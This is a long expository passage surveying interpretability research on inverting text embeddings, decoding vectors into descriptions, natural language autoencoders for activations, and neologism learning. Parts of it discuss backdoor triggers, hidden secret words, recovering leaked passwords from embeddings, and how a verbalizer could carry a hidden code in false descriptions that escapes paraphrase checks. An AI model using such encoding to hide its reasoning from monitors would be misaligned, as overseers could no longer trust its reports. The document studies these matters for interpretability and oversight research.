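If an embedding is injective, no two texts share a vector, but some vectors may not correspond to any text. Inversion is defined only for vectors that some text produces. For any other point, an inversion method can at best return the text whose embedding is nearest, and a practical search may not find that text.

In the two-word colour language, an inverter given the blue-green at (5, 5) has to return "blue" or "green". Each has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the point, and neither is right. A real language has far more texts to choose from, so the nearest one might be close enough. We can roughly estimate whether it would be by counting.

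Take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size that the language model Mistral 7B uses. The number of 32-token strings is

32,000³² ≈ 10¹⁴⁴

GTR-base has 768 dimensions, and only the direction of an embedding matters for the cosine, so we can treat embeddings as points on the surface of a sphere in 768 dimensions. Suppose a text counts as an adequate description of every point that has a cosine of at least 0.9 with its embedding. These points form a cap on the sphere, like the ice cap around a pole. The angle θ from the centre of the cap to its edge has cos θ = 0.9, and therefore sin θ = √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.436. The cap's share of the surface is less than

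(sin θ)⁷⁶⁷ ≈ 0.436⁷⁶⁷ < 10⁻²⁷⁶

Covering the sphere thus takes at least about 10²⁷⁶ caps, but there are only 10¹⁴⁴ strings. Even if the strings were spread out perfectly, their caps would cover less than one part in 10¹³² of the surface, so for nearly every point, the nearest string would have a cosine below 0.77. An older inverter that Morris and colleagues tested produced texts with an average cosine of 0.76, and these shared about half their tokens with the originals but almost none of their phrases.

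The threshold of 0.9 is also low, since Vec2Text's first guesses exceeded it on average and were all wrong. Most of the 10¹⁴⁴ strings are gibberish and would be useless as descriptions.

The count applies to points chosen at random from the whole sphere, but the embeddings of real texts fill only a small part of it, and the points that interest researchers are usually in or near that part. If two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine of c with each other, their midpoint has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each. When c is 0.62, the midpoint's cosine with each is 0.9, so the midpoint between the embeddings of two moderately similar texts is within the threshold of both.

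The other caveat is that the count only rules out coverage by short texts. There are about 10²⁷⁵ strings of 61 tokens and 10²⁷⁹ strings of 62, so strings longer than about 61 tokens are numerous enough to cover the sphere in principle. Whether they do depends on where the embedding model puts them, so a paragraph might describe a point that no sentence can.

Activations have gaps of the same kind. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a steering vector almost surely puts a model in a state that no prompt could produce. When they searched for the prompt nearest to the steered state, they mostly got back the original prompt, which did not reproduce the vector's effect.

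### Recovering the wording without the meaning

Even a perfect inversion reveals little about what a vector represents in the model that uses it. With a table of every possible text and its embedding, anyone could invert an embedding by looking it up, without understanding the texts or knowing what the embeddings are for. The table would work equally well if someone had assigned the vectors at random, provided that no two texts got the same one.

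SipIt is close to such a table, since it runs the model on candidate tokens until the numbers match. Vec2Text, by contrast, depends on the layout of the space, because it uses the difference between two embeddings to work out how to change the text. But it can recover even strings with very little meaning. Seputis and colleagues tried it on leaked passwords. From OpenAI's embeddings, they recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "mafia4", and 4% of the hard ones, but none from GTR-base embeddings.

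Experiments with noise show more directly that an embedding can remain useful for search, its main use, even when the original wording is much harder to recover. When Morris and colleagues added a small random vector to each embedding, search quality fell by only 2%, but the BLEU score for Vec2Text's reconstructions, which measures overlap in short sequences of words, fell to 13% of its previous value. Seputis and colleagues instead rounded the coordinates to 8 bits. On one collection of documents, search quality stayed the same to three decimal places, while the reconstruction score fell from 59 to 19.

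An embedding with noise added is an unnamed point close to a named one. The search engine can still use it in place of the original, so it keeps the information that search relies on. Vec2Text fails on it because exact reconstruction relies on much finer detail, and because Vec2Text was trained only on embeddings without noise. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on noisy embeddings might help. A bad reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a point lacks content, unless the decoder has been tested on points slightly outside its training data.

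Recovering the text also does not show which of its properties the embedding model registers. The sentence about Nabo Gass mentions a painter, a German town and a date. Its vector might be near those of other painters or those of other people born in 1954, and the recovered sentence would be the same either way. A researcher would have to look at the neighbouring points to find out, as with any concept that corresponds to a region of the space.

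### Films that don't exist

Some decoders are designed to handle new points. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) built the Embedding Language Model (ELM), which lets a user put a vector into a prompt and ask questions about it. A small network called an adapter converts the vector to the size the language model takes as input, and the model then processes it like a token embedding. Watkins did something similar with nokens in GPT-J, but ELM is trained to interpret the vectors it receives.

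The vectors represented films, and an embedding model had computed them from plot descriptions and reviews. To create training examples, Tennenholtz and colleagues gave a larger language model a film's title and had it perform 24 tasks, such as summarising the plot, writing a negative review or comparing the film with another. ELM received the same prompts with the vector in place of the title, and learned to produce the same answers. The researchers trained the adapter alone first and then the whole model, and found that training worked only in this order.

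On films that ELM had not been trained on, human raters gave its summaries an average of 0.87 out of 1 for consistency with the plot. It scored much lower, at 0.37, when it had to list the similarities between two films.

The researchers then averaged the vectors of other films with that of "Forrest Gump" and had ELM describe the results. No film has such a vector, so there was no plot or review to compare the descriptions with. They measured semantic consistency instead:

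SC = cos(E(decoded text), z)

Here z is the vector that went into the decoder, and E is the embedding model that made the vectors. A score of 1 means the decoded text has an embedding in exactly the same direction as z. Vec2Text tries to maximise this score, and here it grades the decoded text.

ELM scored higher than GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L, which received a text prompt to combine the two films. As Tennenholtz and colleagues say, this isn't surprising, because the text-only models had no information about the embedding space. A film that blends two plots in words may lie far from the midpoint of their vectors. ELM's scores tended to be lower for points farther from both real films.

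### Clinical trials that nobody ran

Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to clinical trial abstracts in *ctELM*. They connected an open 1,024-dimensional embedding model to Llama 3.1 8B and trained the combined model on five tasks with about 190,000 abstracts. The abstracts average 304 tokens, far more than Vec2Text can usually reconstruct.

To test ctELM on new points, they averaged the embeddings of randomly chosen pairs of abstracts and had it write an abstract for each midpoint. Two medically trained experts then saw each invented abstract next to a real one and had to pick the real one. They chose the invented abstract in 22 of 50 pairs (44%), where guessing would give 50%. The experts also judged abstracts that a version of Vec2Text had reconstructed from the unaltered embeddings of real texts, which should be easier than writing one for a midpoint. They mistook one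 of those 50 for the real abstract (2%).

The numbers are small, and both experts co-wrote the paper. Ondov and colleagues also note that Vec2Text is built on a much smaller language model. Vec2Text's abstracts contained phrases such as "resected apnea" and "cumulative femur relapse", which are easy to spot.

A larger problem is that the test measures whether an abstract is plausible, not whether it matches the vector. A decoder that ignored its input and always wrote a believable abstract would do just as well. In an automated version with GPT-4o in place of the experts, ctELM's abstracts passed as real slightly more often when they came from averaged embeddings than from real ones. Ondov and colleagues take this as evidence that ctELM has learned the range of plausible trials. The result fits equally well with the plausibility coming mostly from Llama, which would write fluently whatever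 the vector. The experiment had no control with random vectors, which could have separated the two explanations.

Their experiment with directions is better evidence that the vector matters. They trained a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of 50 trials with male participants from those of 50 trials with female participants. Half of these trials were real and half were copies with the sex reversed. They added varying amounts of the resulting direction for sex to the embeddings of other trials, scaled the results back to length 1 and decoded them. As the amount increased, more of the abstracts described participants of the other sex, until nearly all did. Small amounts produced a mixture, including some trials with both sexes. A direction for age worked similarly, and some intermediate points gave participants of intermediate ages. These points don't correspond to any known text,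 and the output changed as their positions predict. However, the experiment covers only two properties, both easy to name.

### What semantic consistency can check

The version of ctELM that the experts judged had a mean semantic consistency of 0.86 on embeddings of real abstracts and 0.82 on averaged embeddings. There are reasons not to read much into these scores, even though they sound good.

The version of Vec2Text whose output the experts almost always caught scored 0.82 on real embeddings, so text containing some nonsense can score the same as ctELM's abstracts for the midpoints. The score depends on what the embedding model captures, and a model made for search may give an absurd sentence nearly the same embedding as a sensible one on the same topic.

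A decoder could also score well by copying one of the two abstracts. If the abstracts have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of √(1.5/2), or 0.87, with their midpoint, so a copy of either would beat ctELM. The same is true for any pair with a cosine above about 0.35. A high score on a midpoint therefore doesn't show that the decoder has described something between the two texts. A fair test would give credit only when the decoded text is closer to the midpoint than both originals are.

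A decoded text can also contain errors that barely affect the score. When decoding real embeddings, ctELM replaced the antibiotic telithromycin with clarithromycin and changed the number of patients from 463 to 1,000. A language model used as a judge gave its abstracts an average of 0.34 out of 1 for describing the same trial as the originals, and 0.92 for fluency.

Text decoded from a real abstract's embedding can be checked against the abstract to see whether it names the correct drug. The average of two embeddings has no original abstract and no trial behind it, so a detail such as "463 patients" is neither true nor false. It is only possible to establish that the text is plausible and that its embedding lies near the averaged point. Many texts with different drugs and numbers of patients could meet both conditions, and the details in any one of them may come from the decoder alone.

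If a system uses a vector, a description can still be right or wrong about what the vector does. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested such descriptions with a second model, for vectors that represent viewers rather than films. A recommendation system had learned these vectors from ratings alone, and the dot product of a viewer's vector and a film's vector predicts how much the viewer will like the film. ELM turned each viewer's vector into a written profile of their tastes. A separate program then ranked films using only the profile, and the researchers compared its ranking with the viewer's real ratings.

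The same check works for a viewer who doesn't exist, because the invented vector still predicts a rating for every film. When Tennenholtz and colleagues shifted viewers' vectors towards a particular taste, such as funny films, the rankings based on the profiles agreed even more closely with the vectors' predictions. They suspect this is because extreme tastes are easier to predict. A similar test for ctELM would give people the abstract decoded from an averaged embedding and ask them to predict which real trials a search with that embedding would return first.

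## Describing an activation in sentences and rebuilding it

Tennenholtz and colleagues could train ELM to describe film vectors because a larger model had information about the films and wrote the answers for ELM to learn. A model can't be trained this way to describe activations, because writing the correct descriptions would require knowing everything a language model represents at a given layer and position, and nobody does.

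Early methods relied on the model's existing ability to summarise. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) took an activation from Llama 2, put it into a new prompt where a message would go, and had the same model summarise the "message" without extra training. Patchscopes, from the same period, works similarly. A model will write a summary whatever the vector contains, just as GPT-J defined every noken, so Chen and colleagues scored each word by how much more likely it was with the activation than without it. This helps to separate words that reflect the activation from words the model would have written anyway. If the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may contain only Mount Everest, and the rest may be a likely continuation.

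### Two models with a text between them

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a round trip in place of the missing answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs at Anthropic for three Claude models and several open ones. An NLA is an autoencoder whose code is a text of up to about 500 tokens instead of a short list of numbers. Both halves start as copies of the model under study:

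- The verbalizer V receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes four or five short passages about the activation.
- The reconstructor R reads only those passages and computes a vector ĥ. It keeps the model's layers up to the one that h came from and adds a learned adjustment at the end.

Training has two stages. In the first, the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to compute the activation from the list. Without this stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word.

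The second stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no written summaries:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector.
3. Descriptions with a smaller squared error |h − ĥ|² earn a higher reward, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write similar ones.
4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the error on the same descriptions.

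A description can produce a low reconstruction error without being readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore add a penalty to the reward, again a KL divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. This keeps the descriptions close to the style of Claude's summaries.

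Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose the only colours are "blue" at (8, 2) and "green" at (2, 8), in equal numbers. Their average is (5, 5), and each colour's squared distance from it is 18. If the reconstructions are (7, 3) and (3, 7), each squared error is 2, and the FVE is 1 − 2/18, or 0.89.

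The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. These numbers look better than they would if FVE didn't square the errors. At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction typically misses the activation by √0.3, or about 55%, of the activation's distance from the average.

### What the missing variance could be

Several ordinary explanations could account for the missing 20 to 40%, so it may not be a part of the activation that English can't express.

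The text may be too short. For a vector whose coordinates vary independently and equally along bell curves, information theory sets a minimum for any description:

bits per coordinate ≥ ½ log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

This comes to 0.87 bits for an FVE of 0.7, 1.66 for 0.9 and 3.32 for 0.99. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 would therefore take nearly twice as much information, even if English could express all of it. Real activations vary unevenly, which changes the figures, but more precision still takes more text. To test how much length matters, researchers could train NLAs with limits of 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens. If the FVE levelled off well below 1, length would not be the main problem.

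The reconstructor may also fail to use everything in the text. Researchers could test this by training a larger reconstructor on the same descriptions. Any improvement would have to come from information already in the text. Some of the shortfall probably comes from limited training time, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the FVE grows roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps.

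The missing part could instead be noise, meaning variation that doesn't affect what the model does. One can test this by replacing h with ĥ in the running model and measuring how much its predictions change. That change can then be compared with the effect of shifting h by a random vector of the same length as the reconstruction error.

If the missing part affects the model's behaviour, and neither longer texts nor better reconstructors recover it, the limits of English become a plausible explanation. The next step would be to remove the penalty and let the verbalizer use any sequence of tokens of the same length. The garbled runs suggest that unreadable text can hold more information per token, but so can shorthand, which can be written out in full. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the idea of "unverbalizable" information speculative. Their example is a model with an implanted trigger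 for some behaviour, which other tools can detect but the model may be unable to describe.

The 60 to 80% that the reconstructor recovers isn't necessarily expressible in words either. The reconstructor is a partial copy of the original model, so if a description quotes the passage the model was reading, the reconstructor can process the quotation and recreate much of the activation, including parts that no words describe. NLA descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the context. As with Vec2Text, recovering the wording would then reveal little about what the vector represents. The FVE is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much of an activation words can describe.

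A rising FVE doesn't always mean more useful descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed NLAs for the small open model Qwen3-8B through 500 training steps. Every ability they tested improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions got worse at mentioning the mathematical technique behind an answer and at revealing the period of a book, while reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that other details displace this information in the text because it contributes too little to reconstruction. In other cases, the information may not be in the activation, or the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet.

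Bazzani and Mossing also found information that Qwen3-8B had but didn't report well when asked directly. They had the model judge a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the historical period of a book. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions expressed this information in ordinary words. The verbalizer may have added some inferences of its own, since it is a full language model with extra training.

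### How a false sentence can work as a code

Suppose a verbalizer labels the colour at (8, 2) "green" and the one at (2, 8) "blue", when the correct labels are the reverse. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it rebuilds both points perfectly from the wrong descriptions.

This can happen with any set of descriptions. Let π be a rule that exchanges texts one for one. If the verbalizer applies π to everything it writes, and the reconstructor reverses π before reading, the result is the same as before:

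R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction error is the same for both versions, just as a VAE's training loss is sometimes the same for the original axes and rotated ones. In an NLA, the warm start and the penalty determine which version training produces. They favour true descriptions only if the summaries in the warm start were true.

Researchers tested this in the summer of 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. They trained a control NLA normally and a second NLA using summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. For example, Claude wrote that the craft in an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles came from Portuguese fishing villages. A language model then judged the claims in 1,000 descriptions from each NLA and counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

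| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended up with nearly the same FVE as the control but made less than a tenth as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning also made the control less truthful, although its reconstructions improved.

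The false summaries were partly accurate. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and the NLA's descriptions tended to keep the general topic. For a passage about exercise machines that broke off at "exer", the NLA described a book about exercise programmes, but it quoted "exer" and predicted "exercise" or a similar word. These accurate details may be enough to rebuild the activation. Earlier work had found that deleting the paragraph about the last token ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other paragraphs barely affects it. An NLA trained only on summaries of the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

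The same researchers also added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it from all the descriptions within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and the training does not directly penalize it for being false.

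These results come from one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents. The NLA for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 gave more accurate descriptions, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about specific details judged plausible. Its reconstructions were worse, however, with an FVE of only 0.61.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. But these changes preserve false claims, so the test would miss the kind of code described here. A stricter test needs a reader that hasn't trained alongside the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with both the original reconstructor and an independent one. In the example with swapped colours, a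 reader that had learned the words elsewhere would take "green" to mean green and return the wrong vector.

Rewarding truth directly in a short final phase of training also made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as a judge to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model whose activations are being described is doing with it.

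### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) reject this standard in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation.

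They imagine a description that makes two claims, first that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If someone replaced the second with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words moved the vector, whether or not the new claim was true. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, the score tests designation, but readers take it as a test of interpretation.

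Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, made much the same point about his own results. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that his descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which he took mostly as confirmation that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments that edit a description and observe what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends with "had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through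 the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors, Δ. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Once α was high enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were strange, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

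The edited text in this experiment contains the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply make the model more likely to say "mouse" in any context. Another edit avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it seems to have changed how the model treated the rule. However, the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

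Šekrst and Geld accept that words in a description can move the reconstruction to a region that affects behaviour. They reply that the steering showed what the region does, and that a misleading phrase that led to the same region would have had an equally high reconstruction score. They are right, but the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also treat descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods.

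The reconstructor can turn almost any text into a vector. If a description is edited from rabbits to mice, the difference between the two vectors might therefore steer the model even if the original description was wrong about the activation. A useful control would make the same edit in a description of an unrelated activation and steer with that difference. If this worked equally well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor makes good steering vectors, but not that the verbalizer is accurate.

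A second reply is that true claims matter more to reconstruction than false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, reconstruction error rose more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld answer that closeness to the topic would produce the same order, because true claims are on average the closest. All the deleted claims were also about the text rather than what the model was doing. The trends were noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which is hard to explain if true claims reduce the error much more than false ones. The result supports trusting a description's general themes, but not its individual claims.

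Šekrst and Geld propose a way to test a description's claims about what a state does. A researcher edits one claim and runs the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the vector doesn't change, the score never supported the claim, and the claim should be marked as unverified. If the vector does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two vectors and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would be especially useful for unnamed points, because they have no original text to check the rest of the description against.

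### Descriptions of points that no text produced

NLAs learn only from activations that occurred while a model was reading something. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested them on vectors made by arithmetic. They used NLAs for four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and a standard set of word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activations for the first three words and calculated

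h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

They did this for 30,176 combinations and had the verbalizer describe each result. A description counted as a hit if it contained the fourth word, here "queen".

At the position of the word itself, 80–87% of descriptions contained the fourth word, depending on the model. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word, but one of the added words appeared in 27–34% of them and the other in 45–78%. Programs that use word embeddings have to exclude the three input words from the possible answers, but the NLAs named the right word most often without this step.

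Two checks count against the possibility that the verbalizer described "woman" and then produced "queen" by association. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words contained the fourth word even more often, in 91–95% of cases. When the researchers kept only analogies where the activation for the third word alone never led to the fourth, the hit rate was still 77–82%.

This is some of the best evidence that a decoder can describe a point it was not trained on. The points didn't come from a text, and their descriptions changed as the arithmetic predicts. But the answer to each analogy is already a word, so the arithmetic may just produce a point near that word's activation. The hit rate also doesn't measure whether the rest of the description is true.

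A harder test would use analogies whose answer has no word. "Widow" minus "husband" plus "child" should give something like a person who has lost a child, for which English has no common single word. A verbalizer would pass if it described that point as "a bereaved parent." Researchers could then edit the description and steer the model to check whether it treats the point as meaning a bereaved parent.

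Averages of activations are another kind of point that a model doesn't produce at any single position in a text. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over stretches of text to save computing time, and the effect depended on how widely the information was spread. A secret word that a model was hiding was much easier to find at one particular position, so averaging over more positions made it harder to recover. When a model had invented a fact, signs of the invention were present throughout the passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the window extended beyond the passage. A bad description of an averaged point may therefore mean only that averaging diluted the information.

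### Which states are ready to be spoken

An NLA uses a separately trained model to find words for an activation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to measure whether the original model could produce such words itself.

A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is an activation h at some layer, and the outputs are the final-layer activations at the same position and all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues average the table over positions and 1,000 prompts:

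J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then turn Jh into scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary, in the same way that the model turns its final activation into next-token probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W contains the stored vector for each token, norm rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across many contexts. Averaging finds states that the model could put into words in general, rather than states that happen to lead to a word in one prompt.

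Each token thus gets its own direction in activation space. As with token embeddings, sums of thousands of these directions can probably reach every activation, but a reader would learn nothing from such a sum. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that are sums of only a few token directions with non-negative weights. They usually use no more than 25 directions, few enough for a person to read. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

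That small part has a large effect on what a model reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction made the model answer "Rugby". The researchers also split concept vectors into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder with over 90%. They then swapped one concept for another using each part at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Some of this difference follows from the definition, since the lens selects directions by their effect on later words.

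The remainder can still contain things that have names. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test with a passage in Spanish. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the language. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Something outside the J-space evidently controlled which language the model wrote in, and people have a word for that. So a model can be unable to report a state even when a word for it exists.

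The J-lens's vocabulary is also limited to single tokens, so a concept that takes two tokens appears in pieces or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues found that some readouts make no sense to people, and they can't tell whether these are noise, concepts with longer names, or content that people fail to recognise.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) deals with names longer than one token. One of its prompts describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", a model should first represent a black hole, but the J-lens shows only "black", ranked eighth. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" wouldn't distinguish "black hole" from "hole black". The paper's method, Concept Lens, has the model complete promising first tokens into phrases. It then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt, computes a vector from the activations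 that follow, and compares this vector with the original activation.

Across 2,400 prompts and five models, Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from the J-lens, and 54.5% when it started from a related lens. An earlier method that used a prepared list of phrases did so 21.7% of the time. Replacing one phrase's vector with another's changed the models' answers in the expected direction, so at least some of these phrases correspond to states that the models use.

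Most failures happened because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it by hand, it ranked in the top ten in 80.2–98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the lens. The problem would be worse for a concept with no established phrase, because the method can only rank phrases the model has proposed.

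## New words for machine concepts, and teaching them to people by example

If a concept has no established phrase, researchers could train a new word for it. People might instead learn the concept from examples, without having a word for it.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words, or neologisms, to talk about what models represent. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Even where a model seems to share a human concept, such as positive sentiment or high-quality code, they expect careful inspection to show differences. As an example of a concept that only a machine had, they cite the one behind AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and nobody has worked out the general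 idea behind it.

A good new word is short and combines with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". It also has a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, while "thing" conveys almost nothing. New labels also discourage people from reading human meanings into a machine. OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write the concept as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has identified. But new labels also carry a risk, because a single name can lead people to assume that it refers to a single concept.

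Evidence from chess gives the premise mixed support. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the representations of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which Lomasov and colleagues describe as drifting towards "alien representations". The drop shows that human concepts are harder to recover from the deeper layers, which is weaker evidence than finding a different concept there.

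Some people expect the gap to close as models grow, since models already share far more human concepts than they did a few years ago. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people still can't explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can transform a model's answer, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap. But a superhuman system might have no new concepts and beat people by calculating further with the ones they already use.

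Others would prefer an exact account of a network's circuits to a loose new vocabulary. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and this hasn't been enough to understand the worm.

The strongest objection to coining new words is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, accepting that "it may be possible to derive a natural language description for any concept", but they reply that the description could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat its definition every time they mentioned one. This is a good reason to coin words, but it shows only that they are convenient, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that people can refer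 to a concept without understanding it, so having a word for a structure may not mean that we understand it.

### Training a word

In Watkins's experiments with GPT-J, a person or a random number generator chose the vector that went into the prompt. Neologism learning instead trains a vector to have a chosen effect, then adds it to the vocabulary as a new token.

Hewitt and colleagues first tried this with three new words for Gemma, an open Google model. One made it much better at meeting a required length of several hundred words. Another made its answers more varied. For example, Gemma tends to guess 5 or 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses find a randomly chosen target only about 20% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses covered far more of the range.

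The third word was meant to convey a concept from the model to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" this word. Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, and refusals were often its lowest-scoring answers. So the word revealed something about Gemma's preferences, but we can already describe it in ordinary English by saying that Gemma rates refusals badly. The word "good" would be a useful comparison, because it might shift the scores just as much.

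Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. For each concept, they did the following:

1. They added a token to the vocabulary and gave it the embedding of an ordinary word, "accurate" or "single", as a starting point.
2. They took 700 questions and added a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token.
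3. They paired each request with an answer that showed the concept and one in the model's usual style, using three samples per question, or 2,100 examples in all.
4. They adjusted the new embedding, and nothing else, to make the answers that showed the concept more likely.

Because the rest of the model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples the word closed:

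score = (result with the word − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 22 sentences would therefore score about 50%. A score above 100% means the model went further than the training answers did.

| Concept | Trained word | Paragraph describing the word | Best one-word synonym |
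|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
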